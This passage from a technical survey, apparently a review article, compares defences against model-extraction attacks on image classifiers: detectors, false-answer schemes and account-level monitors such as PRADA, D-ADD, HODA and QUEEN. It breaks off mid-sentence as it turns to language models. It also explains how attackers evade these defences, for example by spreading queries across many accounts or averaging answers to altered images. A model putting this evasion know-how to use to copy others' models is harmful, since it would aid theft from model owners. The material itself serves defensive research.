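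A surrogate-dataset attack could be harder for this method to detect than the tests suggest. Schwarzer and colleagues cite earlier work showing that similar models can rate unfamiliar natural images as more probable than their training data. A model trained on CIFAR-10, for example, may do this with photographs of house numbers. A detector that blocks only improbable images would let those photographs through. The researchers limit their conclusions to generated queries and list attacks with real data as future work.

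### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

These tests usually use similar numbers of honest and attack queries, but a real service probably receives far more honest ones. Suppose 1% of 100,000 queries come from attackers, and a filter classifies about 93% of each group correctly, as with the bird victim. It would flag 930 of the 1,000 attack queries and 6,930 of the 99,000 honest ones. Only 930 of the 7,860 alarms, or about 12%, would be correct.

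In general, if attackers send a share π of the traffic, the share of correct alarms, called the precision, is

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. When π is small, precision depends mostly on the false positive rate. The bird filter would need a false positive rate of about 0.9%, instead of 7%, for half of its alarms to be correct. If attackers sent only 0.1% of the queries, about 1.3% of the existing filter's alarms would be correct.

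The next table shows the same calculation for the detectors in this section, with 1% attack traffic. The rows for generated queries are only for comparison, since those detectors may not work on public photographs.

| Detector and victim | Attack queries | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, Diabetic5 or GTSRB | ImageNet | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| SAME, MNIST | EMNIST digits | 950 | 1,287 | 42% |
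| Filter, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 960 | 3,960 | 20% |
| Model-Guardian, average | Generated | 949 | 4,059 | 19% |
| Filter, CUBS200 | ImageNet | 930 | 6,930 | 12% |
| FlowGuard, CIFAR-10 | Generated (MAZE) | 965 | 16,830 | 5% |
| SAME, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 950 | 43,560 | 2% |
| Filter, Caltech256 | ImageNet | 630 | 43,560 | 1% |

The figures for the best detectors are sensitive to rounding. A false positive rate that rounds to 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which would put the precision between 40% and 67%. An owner would need many thousands of benign test images to measure such a low rate accurately.

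Xie and colleagues observed the same effect by varying the share of attack queries sent to the CIFAR-10 victim. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all thresholds. It fell from 94.2% when attacks made up half of the queries to 50.9% when they made up 1%. The AUROC fell only slightly, from 89.4% to 86.9%, because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC even when most of its alarms are false.

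### What an owner can do with an alarm

The simplest response is to refuse every flagged query. With the bird filter, honest customers would lose 7% of their predictions, whether or not anyone was attacking. A loss that large might be acceptable for a free tool that identifies garden birds, but hardly for one that hospitals use to read retinal scans. The filter's measured rate on retinal scans is 1%, but each refusal still leaves a patient's scan unread.

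Refusing queries also doesn't stop an attack completely. The bird filter would let through about 4,200 of an attacker's 60,000 queries. If the attacker pays for refused queries too, each useful answer costs about 14 times as much. Whether 4,200 answers are enough depends on the task, as Raj and Varma found when they trained clones on 5,000 hard labels.

Suspending an account after a single alarm would be much worse for honest customers. If the filter's errors are independent, a customer who sends 100 bird photographs has a 99.9% chance of triggering at least one alarm. Even with a false positive rate of 1%, the chance is 63%. Real errors probably cluster, so some customers would trigger no alarms, while others, such as those with an unusual camera, would trigger many and find the service nearly useless.

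Owners can instead choose a response that does less harm when the detector wrongly flags a query. Xie and colleagues combined SAME with proof-of-work, which makes the customer's computer solve a puzzle before it receives the prediction. The puzzle gets harder as the anomaly score rises. An honest customer who sends an odd image waits longer but still gets a correct answer, while an attacker who sends thousands of them has to do a lot of computation.

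A detector can also combine its verdicts on many queries. After 1,000 queries, the bird filter would flag about 70 from a typical honest customer and 930 from a Knockoff Nets attacker, so the totals are much easier to tell apart than single images. Model-Guardian ends a customer's access only after at least 50,000 queries, and only if more than half of them triggered alarms. That rule would rarely affect honest customers, but it would let an attacker make 50,000 queries first, which is most of the query budget in the original Knockoff Nets experiments.

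Other detectors pool evidence across queries from the start. *FDINet* (2023) argues that a single query carries too little information to identify an attacker and averages its verdicts over a batch. *QUEEN* (2024) gives each query a sensitivity score and adds up the scores for each user. Pooling reduces false alarms but requires knowing which queries come from the same source. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their cut-off rule can't resist an attacker who divides the queries among several accounts.

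## Defences that give suspicious queries false answers

An owner who suspects a query can answer it falsely instead of refusing it. The attacker then pays for the false answer, adds it to the transfer set and trains the clone on it. Suppose the owner uses Atli and colleagues' bird filter and an attacker sends 60,000 queries. If the owner refuses the flagged queries, the attacker can still train on the 4,200 real predictions that get through. If the owner answers the flagged queries falsely, those real predictions make up only 7% of the transfer set. A refusal also shows the attacker which queries the detector caught, while a false answer looks like any other prediction. But false answers make the detector's mistakes more harmful, because an honest customer who gets one has no reason to doubt it.

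### How Adaptive Misinformation works

Adaptive Misinformation, Kariyappa and Qureshi's defence, combines a detector, a second classifier that gives wrong answers, and a formula that mixes that classifier's output with the victim's. The detector compares the victim's maximum softmax probability (MSP) with a threshold τ. The owner trains the victim with outlier exposure, which lowers its MSP on unfamiliar images.

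The second classifier, the misinformation model f̂, learns from the same labelled images as the victim, but its training rewards it for avoiding the correct class y:

loss = −log(1 − f̂(x, y))

Here f̂(x, y) is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The loss is 1.20 when that probability is 0.7 and 0.11 when it is 0.1. In a preprint, Kariyappa and Qureshi called this the reverse cross-entropy loss. It doesn't favour any particular wrong class. They wanted the false answers to be uncorrelated with the victim's real predictions, so that an attacker could learn nothing about them. That is plausible for the tasks they tested, which had at least ten classes. It would be hard to achieve with two classes, because the only wrong answer is the other class.

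The customer receives a weighted average of the two models' predictions:

y′ = (1 − α) · f(x) + α · f̂(x)

α = 1 / (1 + exp(ν(MSP − τ)))

f(x) is the victim's prediction, and ν is a growth rate that controls how abruptly α changes near the threshold. Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν to 1,000. With τ = 0.9, a familiar image with an MSP of 0.99 gives an exponent of 90, so α is about 10⁻³⁹ and the customer gets the victim's prediction. An unfamiliar image with an MSP of 0.49 gives an exponent of −410, so α is almost exactly 1 and the answer comes from the misinformation model. The two predictions mix noticeably only within a few thousandths of the threshold. At an MSP of 0.901, for example, α is 0.27.

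The formula therefore works as a switch. With ν = 10, α would be 0.29 for the familiar image, so the misinformation model would supply 29% of the answer given to an honest customer.

Raising the threshold τ catches more attack queries and misleads more honest customers. The paper mistakenly states that lowering τ does this, but under its own equation a query with an MSP of 0.85 gets a false answer when τ is 0.9 and a true one when τ is 0.8. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) confirms the effect of raising τ in a test on CIFAR-10, where higher thresholds gave better protection but reduced the victim's accuracy from 91.6% without the defence to as low as 85.1%.

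### Comparison with Prediction Poisoning

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested the defence on four victims, trained on MNIST digits, FashionMNIST clothing, CIFAR-10 and Flowers-17, which contains photographs of 17 kinds of flower. The Knockoff Nets attacker could send each victim up to 50,000 queries and gave the clone the same architecture as the victim. The attacker sent handwritten characters to the two greyscale victims, CIFAR-100 images to the CIFAR-10 victim and ImageNet photographs to the flower victim.

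They compared it with Prediction Poisoning, which Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz proposed in 2019. That defence also returns a weighted average, but it uses the same weight α for every query, suspicious or not:

y′ = (1 − α) · f(x) + α · η

The owner chooses the false probabilities η to misdirect the clone's training. Each training example pushes the clone's parameters in some direction, called the gradient, and η makes this direction differ as much as possible from the one the real prediction would give. Finding η requires several gradient computations per query. Kariyappa and Qureshi say this increases computation by several orders of magnitude, whereas their own defence less than doubles it.

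On Flowers-17, a clone reached 63.6% accuracy under Prediction Poisoning and 14.3% under Adaptive Misinformation, while the victim scored about 91% in both cases. Random guessing would give about 6%, so the clone made under Adaptive Misinformation was nearly useless.

With this defence, honest customers got about 7 fewer correct answers per 100 images than with the undefended flower classifier, which had an accuracy of 98.2%. The paper's abstract reports a loss of less than 0.5%, alongside a drop in clone accuracy of up to 40%, but the 0.5% figure must refer to a weaker setting or another victim.

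Prediction Poisoning did worse partly because it alters every answer. As the owner increases α, false classes start to score higher than the true ones, and the victim's accuracy on honest queries falls sharply towards zero. Even then, the MNIST and Flowers-17 clones stayed close to 50% accuracy. The altered answers still contained information about the real ones. Suppose the real prediction is 0.7 for sparrow, 0.2 for wren and 0.1 for finch, and the owner mixes it equally with a false prediction of 1 for finch. The result is 0.35 for sparrow, 0.10 for wren and 0.55 for finch. The top class is now wrong, but sparrow still scores much higher than wren, so the clone can learn from the difference.

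Kariyappa and Qureshi also tested a defence that changes the probabilities but always keeps the top class. It hardly helped, because the attacker could train on the top class alone.

### When honest customers get false answers

In *MisGUIDE*, Gurve, Behera and colleagues (2024) object that Adaptive Misinformation gives wrong answers to legitimate users whenever the detector mistakes a familiar image for an unfamiliar one. Kariyappa and Qureshi accept these errors and let the owner decide how many to allow by choosing a threshold that keeps average accuracy above a required level.

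Average accuracy can stay high even when a small group of customers gets mostly false answers. Suppose 95% of customers get correct answers 98% of the time, while the other 5% use an unusual camera and get almost only false answers. Average accuracy is still about 93%. The harm from false answers also depends on the task. If the service refuses a clinic's retinal scan, the staff know they need another opinion, but a false grade could lead them to send home a patient who needs treatment.

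Kariyappa and Qureshi also acknowledge that with any defence that alters predictions, customers can't rely on the returned probabilities in later processing. For instance, a clinic that sends uncertain scans to a specialist might never send one that received a confident false grade.

### When attackers suspect false answers

An attacker who knows about the defence could try to discard the false answers. The defence returns the victim's real prediction only when its MSP is high, so the confidence of an answer may reveal which model produced it, as Kariyappa and Qureshi concede. They reply that the attacker would still need many more queries, because few would get real answers, and that the owner could adjust the two models so that their confidence looks the same. They give no experiment to support either reply, and making the victim less confident would also change the probabilities that honest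 customers see.

How many extra queries the attacker needs depends on the detector. Atli and colleagues measured a 39% true positive rate for MSP on birds. At that rate, 61% of the attacker's queries would still get real answers. Outlier exposure, which they didn't use, might raise the share of queries caught.

Kariyappa and Qureshi concede that an attacker with unlimited examples could copy both the victim model and its defence. They expect the query budget to prevent this and suggest that the owner could block accounts that send many out-of-distribution images.

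### An ensemble that disagrees about unfamiliar images

Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2021), in *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models*, describe a defence that misleads attackers without a detector. The owner trains several classifiers, five in their experiments, to agree on familiar images and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Each query goes to one of them. If the classifiers identify birds, two similar photographs of sofas might go to different classifiers and be labelled "sparrow" and "finch". Many such contradictions make it hard to train a clone that follows a consistent rule.

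The members train together on this loss:

loss = (1/N) Σᵢ CE(y, ŷᵢ) + λ · log Σₐ﹤ᵦ exp(cos(ỹₐ, ỹᵦ))

The first term is the average error of the N members on familiar images. The second compares the predictions ỹ of every pair of members, a and b, on an outlier image. Their cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when the two predictions are identical and 0 when they share no classes. If one member predicts 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and another 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, their similarity is 0.26. The logarithm and exponentials make the term smoothly approximate the highest similarity of any pair, so training concentrates on the pairs that agree most.

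A secret function of the image, called a hash, selects which member answers. Kariyappa and colleagues used the output of a small network trained on an unrelated secret task, such as reading house numbers. This output usually stays the same when someone rotates an image slightly or changes its brightness. An ordinary cryptographic hash would change completely after a tiny change to the image, so an attacker could get answers from several members by sending near-copies.

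Honest customers lose little accuracy, because every member of the ensemble has learned the right answers for familiar images. On all five victims, the ensemble's accuracy was within half a percentage point of a single model's. Training and storage require about five times the resources, but answering a query takes almost the same amount of computation, since only one member and the small hash network run.

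The table shows the clones' accuracy after a Knockoff Nets attack with 50,000 queries. The ordinary ensemble has five members that were not trained to disagree. Kariyappa and colleagues set Adaptive Misinformation's threshold so that its honest accuracy matched the diverse ensemble's.

| Victim (queries) | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation | Ordinary ensemble | Diverse ensemble | Diverse ensemble, averaged answers |
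|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (FashionMNIST) | 90.2% | 83.5% | 88.0% | 51.3% | 72.0% |
| FashionMNIST (MNIST) | 34.8% | 27.5% | 30.1% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (CIFAR-100) | 85.4% | 77.2% | 84.3% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (CIFAR-10) | 53.0% | 51.0% | 50.4% | 41.2% | 51.0% |
| Flowers-17 (Indoor67) | 69.9% | 27.2% | 54.8% | 30.2% | 54.8% |

The diverse ensemble gave the best protection for every victim except Flowers-17, where Adaptive Misinformation did slightly better. Switching between ordinary models helped much less, so most of the benefit comes from training the ensemble's models to disagree. The CIFAR-10 clone still reached 0.73 times the victim's accuracy, which might be good enough for some uses.

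Adaptive Misinformation looks much weaker in these tests than in its original ones. When it had to avoid giving honest customers false answers, it lowered the CIFAR-100 clone's accuracy by only 2 percentage points and the CIFAR-10 clone's by 8.

The last column shows what happened when Kariyappa and colleagues simulated an attacker who averages the answers to five altered copies of each image to smooth out the disagreements. This takes five times as many queries. The attacker regained 83% of the accuracy lost to the defence on CIFAR-100, and more than half on Flowers-17 and MNIST. On the other two victims, averaging made the clone slightly worse. The researchers point out that the clones were still less accurate than those of an undefended model, but on CIFAR-100 the gap was only 2 points.

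### Protection depends on the outliers

Both defences require the owner to choose outliers before knowing what an attacker will send. For the diverse ensemble, Kariyappa and colleagues used Japanese characters with the two greyscale victims, Tiny Images with the CIFAR victims, and ImageNet with the flower classifier. None of these was the attacker's dataset, but the members still disagreed about the attacker's queries more than those of an ordinary ensemble did. The CIFAR test was favourable, though, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of Tiny Images.

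Xie and colleagues argue that such defences work poorly when the outliers differ a lot from the real attack queries. In their MNIST tests, the owner always used Japanese characters as outliers. A detector based on outlier exposure perfectly separated honest queries from images made by a generator, with an AUROC of 100%, but scored only 58.7% on JBDA's queries. The diverse ensemble scored 100% on the generated images and 66.1% on JBDA's queries. Each detector's score on Knockoff Nets queries fell between its other two.

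These figures measure detection, not a clone's accuracy, but the original experiments are consistent with them. Against JBDA, the ensemble lowered the FashionMNIST clone's accuracy by less than 1 point. JBDA's queries start from real examples of the victim's task, and the ensemble's members have learned to give matching predictions on such images.

Xie and colleagues' version of the ensemble also lowered accuracy for honest customers by about 3 points, so the original half-point limit may not hold for a new task.

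### Random answers in MisGUIDE

Gurve and colleagues designed MisGUIDE mainly to stop attackers who generate their queries. The owner fine-tunes a Vision Transformer on the victim's images to serve as the detector. The detector flags queries by their Mahalanobis distance. A flagged query gets a random answer with probability p and the victim's real prediction otherwise. The recommended p is 0.7, so each flagged query has a 30% chance of getting the real prediction, whether it comes from an attacker or from an honest customer flagged by mistake.

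The detector separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, a difficult task, with an AUROC of 98.0%. But the same network's maximum softmax probability (MSP) reached 97.7%, so the detector's performance comes mostly from the pretrained network rather than the distance score.

The clear advantage of random answers is that nobody can recover the true answers from them. *QUEEN* treats attackers who recover the original probabilities from altered ones as the greatest threat to its own defence. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes attacks that do this by averaging the answers to several versions of an image. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) concludes that earlier defences based on altered predictions are ineffective against the latest attacks of this kind.

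Gurve and colleagues also ran one test with Knockoff Nets queries and four ways of training the clone, including one that tries to recover the real predictions. The clones reached 14% to 17% accuracy, compared with the 71% to 86% that Gurve and colleagues report for clones made under ModelGuard. The victim kept 93.8% accuracy. This test is the paper's only evidence on surrogate datasets, and the conclusion still lists a comparison with ModelGuard as future work.

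### Two very different results for the same defence

MisGUIDE (Gurve and colleagues) and Model-Guardian (Yang and colleagues) both report retests of Adaptive Misinformation against the generator attack DFME. In both papers, the victims were ResNet-34s trained on CIFAR-10 and the clones were ResNet-18s. The 2024 columns show the MisGUIDE results, and the 2025 columns show the Model-Guardian results.

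| Defence | Victim, 2024 | Clone, 2024 | Victim, 2025 | Clone, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 88.4% | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 77.2% | 14.0% | 94.6% | 82.0% |
| Diverse ensemble | – | – | 95.1% | 83.7% |
| Prediction Poisoning | – | – | 95.2% | 70.5% |
| MisGUIDE | 91.8% | 22.5% | – | – |
| Model-Guardian | – | – | 95.5% | 11.8% |

Adaptive Misinformation made the clone almost useless in the 2024 test but barely affected it in the 2025 test. Judging by the victims' accuracy, the defence's threshold probably made most of the difference. In the 2024 test, the defence gave false answers to a large share of honest queries, while in the 2025 test it spared nearly all of them and probably let most attack queries through as well. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) warns that defences which add noise need careful calibration. A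 clone's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the victim's accuracy under the same setting.

In Gurve and colleagues' table, the clone is less accurate under the older defence, Adaptive Misinformation, than under MisGUIDE, although they write that MisGUIDE defends better. MisGUIDE's advantage is that it lowered accuracy for honest customers by 3.7 points, compared with 18.3 for Adaptive Misinformation. A loss of 3.7 points at p = 0.7 still means that the detector flagged at least 5% of honest images.

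### Flattened answers in Model-Guardian

Yang and colleagues avoid giving honest customers a wrong class. When Model-Guardian flags a query, it adds the same number r to each of the K probabilities and rescales them so that they add up to 1:

p″ = (p + r) / (1 + K · r)

With r = 0.5, the predicted probabilities change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.48, 0.28 and 0.24. Sparrow still has the highest probability, so an honest customer who only needs the name of the bird gets the same answer. The clone learns from much flatter probabilities.

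Applying flattening to every query, without a detector, reduced the DFME clone's accuracy from 88.1% to 53.5%. The full system reduced it to 11.8%, mostly by detecting the attack and ending the customer's access after 50,000 queries. The detector and cut-off without flattening reduced it to 15.2%. Attacks of this kind use millions of queries, so the cut-off comes very early.

A Knockoff Nets attacker could finish before the cut-off, and flattening would then provide most of the protection. But flattening keeps the top class, and hard labels alone can be enough to train a useful clone.

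## Detectors that watch a customer's whole series of queries

An account-level detector evaluates a customer's queries together, so it can use signals too weak to act on in a single image.

### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose a per-query detector flags 7% of honest queries and only 15% of an attacker's. A single flag is then poor evidence of an attack. After n queries, however, the attacker's expected number of flags exceeds the honest customer's by this many standard deviations, with p₀ = 0.07 and p₁ = 0.15:

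gap = √n · (p₁ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)) ≈ 0.31 · √n

Over 500 queries, an honest customer collects about 35 flags, with a standard deviation of 5.7. The attacker collects about 75, which is seven standard deviations more. Acting on every account with more than 52 flags would affect more than 99% of such attackers but only about 0.2% of honest customers.

Over ten queries, the gap is only about one standard deviation. Acting on two or more flags would catch 46% of attackers but also 15% of honest customers. The benefit of pooling depends on how many queries come from each account. If 60,000 attack queries are split among 120 accounts, each account sends 500 and stands out clearly, but with 6,000 accounts, each sends ten and looks much like an honest one. Opening thousands of accounts takes money and effort, and many providers limit how many accounts one person can open.

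Pooling also removes only random errors. The calculation assumes that the detector flags 7% of each honest customer's queries. A clinic with an unusual scanner might have 15% of its scans flagged, and after 500 scans its total would look like the attacker's. Collecting more queries would only make the owner more certain of the wrong conclusion. An account-level detector works best when honest customers differ much less from one another than they do from attackers.

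### PRADA and the distances between queries

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) proposed an early account-level detector for deep networks. The detector uses only the distances between images, not what they show. For each new query, it finds the most similar earlier query that the victim put in the same class and records the pixel-by-pixel Euclidean distance between the two. To save memory, it stores only images that are far enough from those already stored.

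Once an account has produced more than 100 distances, PRADA drops the extreme ones and tests whether the rest follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. It uses the Shapiro–Wilk statistic:

W = (Σᵢ aᵢ d₍ᵢ₎)² / Σᵢ (dᵢ − d̄)²

Here d₍ᵢ₎ are the distances sorted by size, d̄ is their average, and the constants aᵢ are computed from the sorted values expected in a normal sample. W is close to 1 when the distances are normally distributed and lower when they are not. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold δ.

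The idea comes from the geometric result that distances between random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, are almost normally distributed. Juuti and colleagues expected distances between honest queries to follow a similar distribution. In JBDA, however, the attacker makes each query by moving the pixels of an earlier image by a fixed step. For a digit of 28 × 28 pixels and a step of 0.1, the new image is always 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the old one, so hundreds of such queries produce a spike at 2.8 instead of a bell curve.

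PRADA detects this pattern quickly. When the JBDA attacker targeted a victim model trained on MNIST, starting with 100 real digits, PRADA raised the alarm after 120 queries. Against a traffic-sign model, the attacker started with 430 real images, and PRADA raised the alarm as soon as the synthetic images began. At these thresholds, it raised no false alarms on honest clients, who each sent about 6,000 images.

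The threshold δ was harder to set for traffic signs. Some of the simulated honest clients sent 30 similar pictures of each sign, taken from a car approaching it. The distances between their queries were far from normally distributed, so δ had to be low to avoid false alarms, and PRADA then missed one of the four attacks. With a higher δ, PRADA detected that attack after 440 queries but raised many false alarms on the car's pictures.

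### Why natural surrogate images pass the test

PRADA doesn't check whether the images fit the victim's task. When Juuti and colleagues tested it for false alarms, they included clients that sent pure random noise, and with suitable thresholds these clients caused no alarms. A Knockoff Nets attacker who picks photographs at random from a large pool sends a similar stream, because in both the images are independent draws from one source, with no fixed steps between them. Juuti and colleagues designed PRADA for attackers who have few natural images and explicitly set aside those who have many.

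*HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2021) later confirmed the weakness by testing PRADA on a CIFAR-10 victim. After 500 queries, PRADA had caught 96.7% of JBDA accounts, but only 4.4% of accounts that sent CIFAR-100 images and 1.6% of those that sent Tiny ImageNet images.

PRADA reacts to some natural images, but not consistently. For CIFAR-100 images sent to a CIFAR-10 victim, Sadeghzadeh and colleagues measured an AUROC of 85.7%, while *D-ADD* reports 41.8%. For the reverse pairing, the figures are 31.9% and 85.5%, respectively. An AUROC below 50% means the attacker's distances looked more normal than an honest customer's. The two sources report nearly opposite results, so PRADA's response seems to depend on details of the experiment and not on whether the images suit the task.

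SEAT, which Zhang, Chen and Wagner proposed in 2021, looks for many similar images among one account's queries. This makes it well suited to detecting JBDA, whose queries are near-copies of one another. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues consider SEAT ineffective against Knockoff Nets because random photographs from a varied pool rarely resemble one another, which is also why PRADA fails.

### D-ADD and the distribution of an account's queries

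Other detectors compare an account's queries with the victim's training images instead of with one another. The defence in *D-ADD* assumes that an honest customer's images are, on the whole, more like the training data than an attacker's, though individual images may not be.

The owner starts by computing the average features μ_c and the covariance matrix Σ_c of the training images in each class c. For every account, D-ADD then keeps a sliding window with the features of the latest N queries. It sorts them by the class the victim predicted and computes the average m_c and covariance S_c of each group. The squared Fréchet distance measures how far each group is from the training images of its class:

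d_c = ‖μ_c − m_c‖² + tr(Σ_c + S_c − 2(Σ_c S_c)^½)

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose that feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for the training sparrows. An honest customer's sparrows might have an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.9, which gives a distance of 0.02. Pictures of furniture that the victim classifies as sparrows might have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, which gives 1.25. Some of the furniture could lie close to the sparrow average, but the group is too spread out to match the training sparrows.

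The account's score is the average of these distances, weighted by the number of queries n_c in each group:

score = Σ_c (n_c / N) · d_c

Comparing queries with the training data class by class protects customers with narrow interests from false alarms. Someone who photographs only sparrows sends a mix of images very different from the training set's, but their pictures still match its sparrow images. In tests with such customers, a version of D-ADD that ignored the classes did badly.

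D-ADD uses short windows of 16 queries for victims with ten classes and 32 for the others. A window of 32 queries to a CIFAR-100 victim rarely holds more than one or two images of any class. A single image has no spread, so S_c is zero and d_c is a constant plus the image's squared distance from the class average. With many classes, D-ADD therefore works much like averaging a per-query distance score over the window, and much of its advantage probably comes from the averaging.

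Honest customers may also have different cameras or backgrounds. To allow for this, D-ADD moves each query's features f part of the way towards the class averages, weighted by the victim's probabilities y_c:

f′ = (1 − α) · f + α · Σ_c y_c μ_c

With α = 0.5, an image that the victim confidently classifies as a sparrow moves about halfway to the sparrow average. An unfamiliar image with spread-out probabilities is pulled towards several averages at once, without ending up near any of them. On CIFAR-100, this step cut the share of attack queries that D-ADD missed from more than 30% to less than 5%. The step could hurt detection if the victim is confident about every image, like the retinal victim in the original Knockoff Nets experiments, because it would also pull the attacker's images towards a class average. The published tests don't include such a victim.

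### D-ADD against Knockoff Nets

When an account's score exceeds a threshold, D-ADD returns a random label. The table shows the results against Knockoff Nets. The detection columns give the share of attack queries caught at a 5% false positive rate. (*D-ADD* counts honest accounts as the "positive" cases, so its own "false positive rate" is the share of attack queries that get through.) The last two columns give the clone's accuracy.

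| Victim (queries) | MSP | PRADA | D-ADD | Clone, no defence | Clone, D-ADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (FashionMNIST) | 94.7% | 4.4% | 100% | 97.2% | 10.2% |
| FashionMNIST (MNIST) | 9.4% | 4.8% | 100% | 48.7% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (CIFAR-100) | 65.5% | 4.5% | 99.97% | 87.1% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (CIFAR-10) | 39.9% | 29.8% | 95.2% | 49.3% | 3.2% |
| Flowers-17 (Indoor67) | 48.8% | 82.4% | 100% | 82.4% | 6.9% |

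D-ADD detected nearly all the attack queries and kept every clone's accuracy close to chance. Accuracy for honest customers fell by at most 0.4 percentage points. On the first three victim models, PRADA did no better than flagging queries at random. Because D-ADD returns random labels, it also works when the attacker trains only on the top predicted class.

*D-ADD* also compares these clones with clones made under Adaptive Misinformation and the diverse ensemble, and the clones made under its own defence are far worse. The figures for the two older defences are identical to those Kariyappa and colleagues published in 2021 for their own victim models, so the comparison probably mixes results from different networks. However, the differences are too large for this to explain most of them.

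A more demanding test used honest customers whose images came from another source. They sent the MNIST victim handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, and the CIFAR-10 victim pictures from STL-10, which has nearly the same classes but sharper images. Some customers sent images from only three or seven of the classes. D-ADD still caught 94% to 98% of the attack queries at a false positive rate of 5%, compared with about 42% to 43% for MSP. This is much better evidence than tests in which honest customers send images from the victim's own test set.

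However, each of these tests sets the threshold to give a 5% false positive rate for its particular customers. An owner has to set the threshold in advance, perhaps using only their own test images, and would then flag more than 5% of customers whose images differ. The clone accuracies and the small loss of accuracy for honest customers were also measured on the victim's own test images. *D-ADD* doesn't report how accurate the service would be for the Postal Service or STL-10 customers at the same threshold.

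The defence also worked when the attacker had some real images from the task. An attacker who mixed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images into the surrogate queries got a clone with 89.4% accuracy from an undefended victim. Under D-ADD the clone reached 27.5%, well below the 70.5% the attacker could get from the 5,000 real images alone.

D-ADD uses short windows, so it depends less on long query histories than PRADA does, but an attacker with many accounts can still weaken it. *D-ADD* argues that the attacker would need thousands of accounts, because Knockoff Nets requires 6 million queries. The paper's own experiments used only 15,620 to 60,000 queries, so it overestimates the number of accounts needed.

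### HODA and how quickly the victim learned to classify an image

HODA, a detector by Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, uses several snapshots of the victim model that its owner saves during training. It runs each query through every snapshot and records when the predicted class stops changing. If five snapshots predict finch, wren, sparrow, sparrow and sparrow, the prediction settles at the third. Predictions settle early for most images from the victim's task and tend to settle late for unrelated images.

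HODA counts how many of an account's queries settle at each snapshot and compares the resulting histogram with one for images from honest users. It compares them by Pearson distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between the two histograms. The alarm threshold is the largest distance among 40,000 simulated series of queries from honest users, so the owner needs no examples of attacks to set it.

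With 11 snapshots, HODA caught every simulated Knockoff Nets account after 100 queries, whether the victim was trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, birds or Caltech256. It wrongly flagged at most 0.02% of honest accounts. HODA succeeded on Caltech256 even though Atli and colleagues' per-query filter had done poorly on that task. Single images from ImageNet and Caltech256 are hard to tell apart, but sets of 100 from each differ clearly.

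The tiny false positive rate depends on how Sadeghzadeh and colleagues simulated honest customers. Each simulated customer sent a random sample of images from the victim's test set, and they set the threshold using other images from the same set. The honest customers therefore differed only by chance. This is the ideal case for pooling, and real customers would probably trigger more false alarms.

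The same experiments show how much detection depends on the number of queries when the signal is weaker. VarDetect, another detector from 2021, compresses images with an autoencoder, then compares an account's images with those of honest users. When attackers queried the CIFAR-10 victim with CIFAR-100 images, VarDetect caught 0.7% of them after 100 queries and 73.8% after 500.

HODA stores only 11 counts per account, while PRADA stored about 30 megabytes of images for a traffic-sign customer with 6,000 queries. But HODA adds computation, because 11 networks rather than one have to classify every query.

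### QUEEN and the coverage of each class

*QUEEN* tracks how much of each class an account's queries have covered. A small network maps the victim's features onto a plane, where the images of each class form a cluster. Classifiers trained on images from the centre of each cluster did better than those trained on images from the edges, so *QUEEN* treats central queries as the most useful to an attacker. It defines the most sensitive region of each class as a circle around the cluster's centre, with a radius d̄ equal to the training images' average distance from that centre.

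Each new query inside the circle covers a small disc around itself, as long as it doesn't overlap with earlier ones. The coverage of a class is

coverage = (r² / d̄²) · Σ s²

where r sets the size of the discs and s is the query's sensitivity, which falls from 0.92 at the centre to 0.5 at the edge. If r is a twentieth of d̄, an account reaches a coverage of 0.2 after 95 to 320 separate queries in one class. Beyond that threshold, new queries in the class get false probabilities, which the owner calculates as

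ỹ = 2ŷ − y

Here y is the victim's real prediction and ŷ is an estimate of what the attacker's clone would predict, based on models the owner has trained. If y is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for sparrow, wren and finch, and the clone would predict 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the customer receives 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. This false answer pushes the clone away from sparrow as hard as the real one would have pushed it towards sparrow.

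In a test of QUEEN on CIFAR-10 with 50,000 Knockoff Nets queries, a clone trained on the returned probabilities reached 10.0% accuracy, no better than guessing, but a clone trained only on the top classes reached 81.2%, compared with 83.8% without a defence. Surrogate images probably fall mostly outside the sensitive circles. For images outside them, QUEEN changes the probabilities but keeps the top class, regardless of the account's earlier queries. Tracking coverage may therefore add little protection against this attack.

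Coverage also isn't specific to attackers. A busy customer of a bird classifier sends thousands of real bird photos, which land inside the circles and fill them. The victim's accuracy in the CIFAR-10 test fell from 92.7% to 90.0%, which suggests that the defence gave false answers to some honest queries too.

### Tests on language-model traffic

Attackers copy language models in much the same way, by sending text prompts to an API and training a clone on the responses. Three studies from 2026 tested whether judging many queries together also detects these attacks.

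In June, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, proposed a detector that judges a window of 1,500 queries, which may come from one account or several. An encoder turns each query into a list of numbers that reflect its meaning. The detector then compares the window with past honest queries by their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which VarDetect had used for images:

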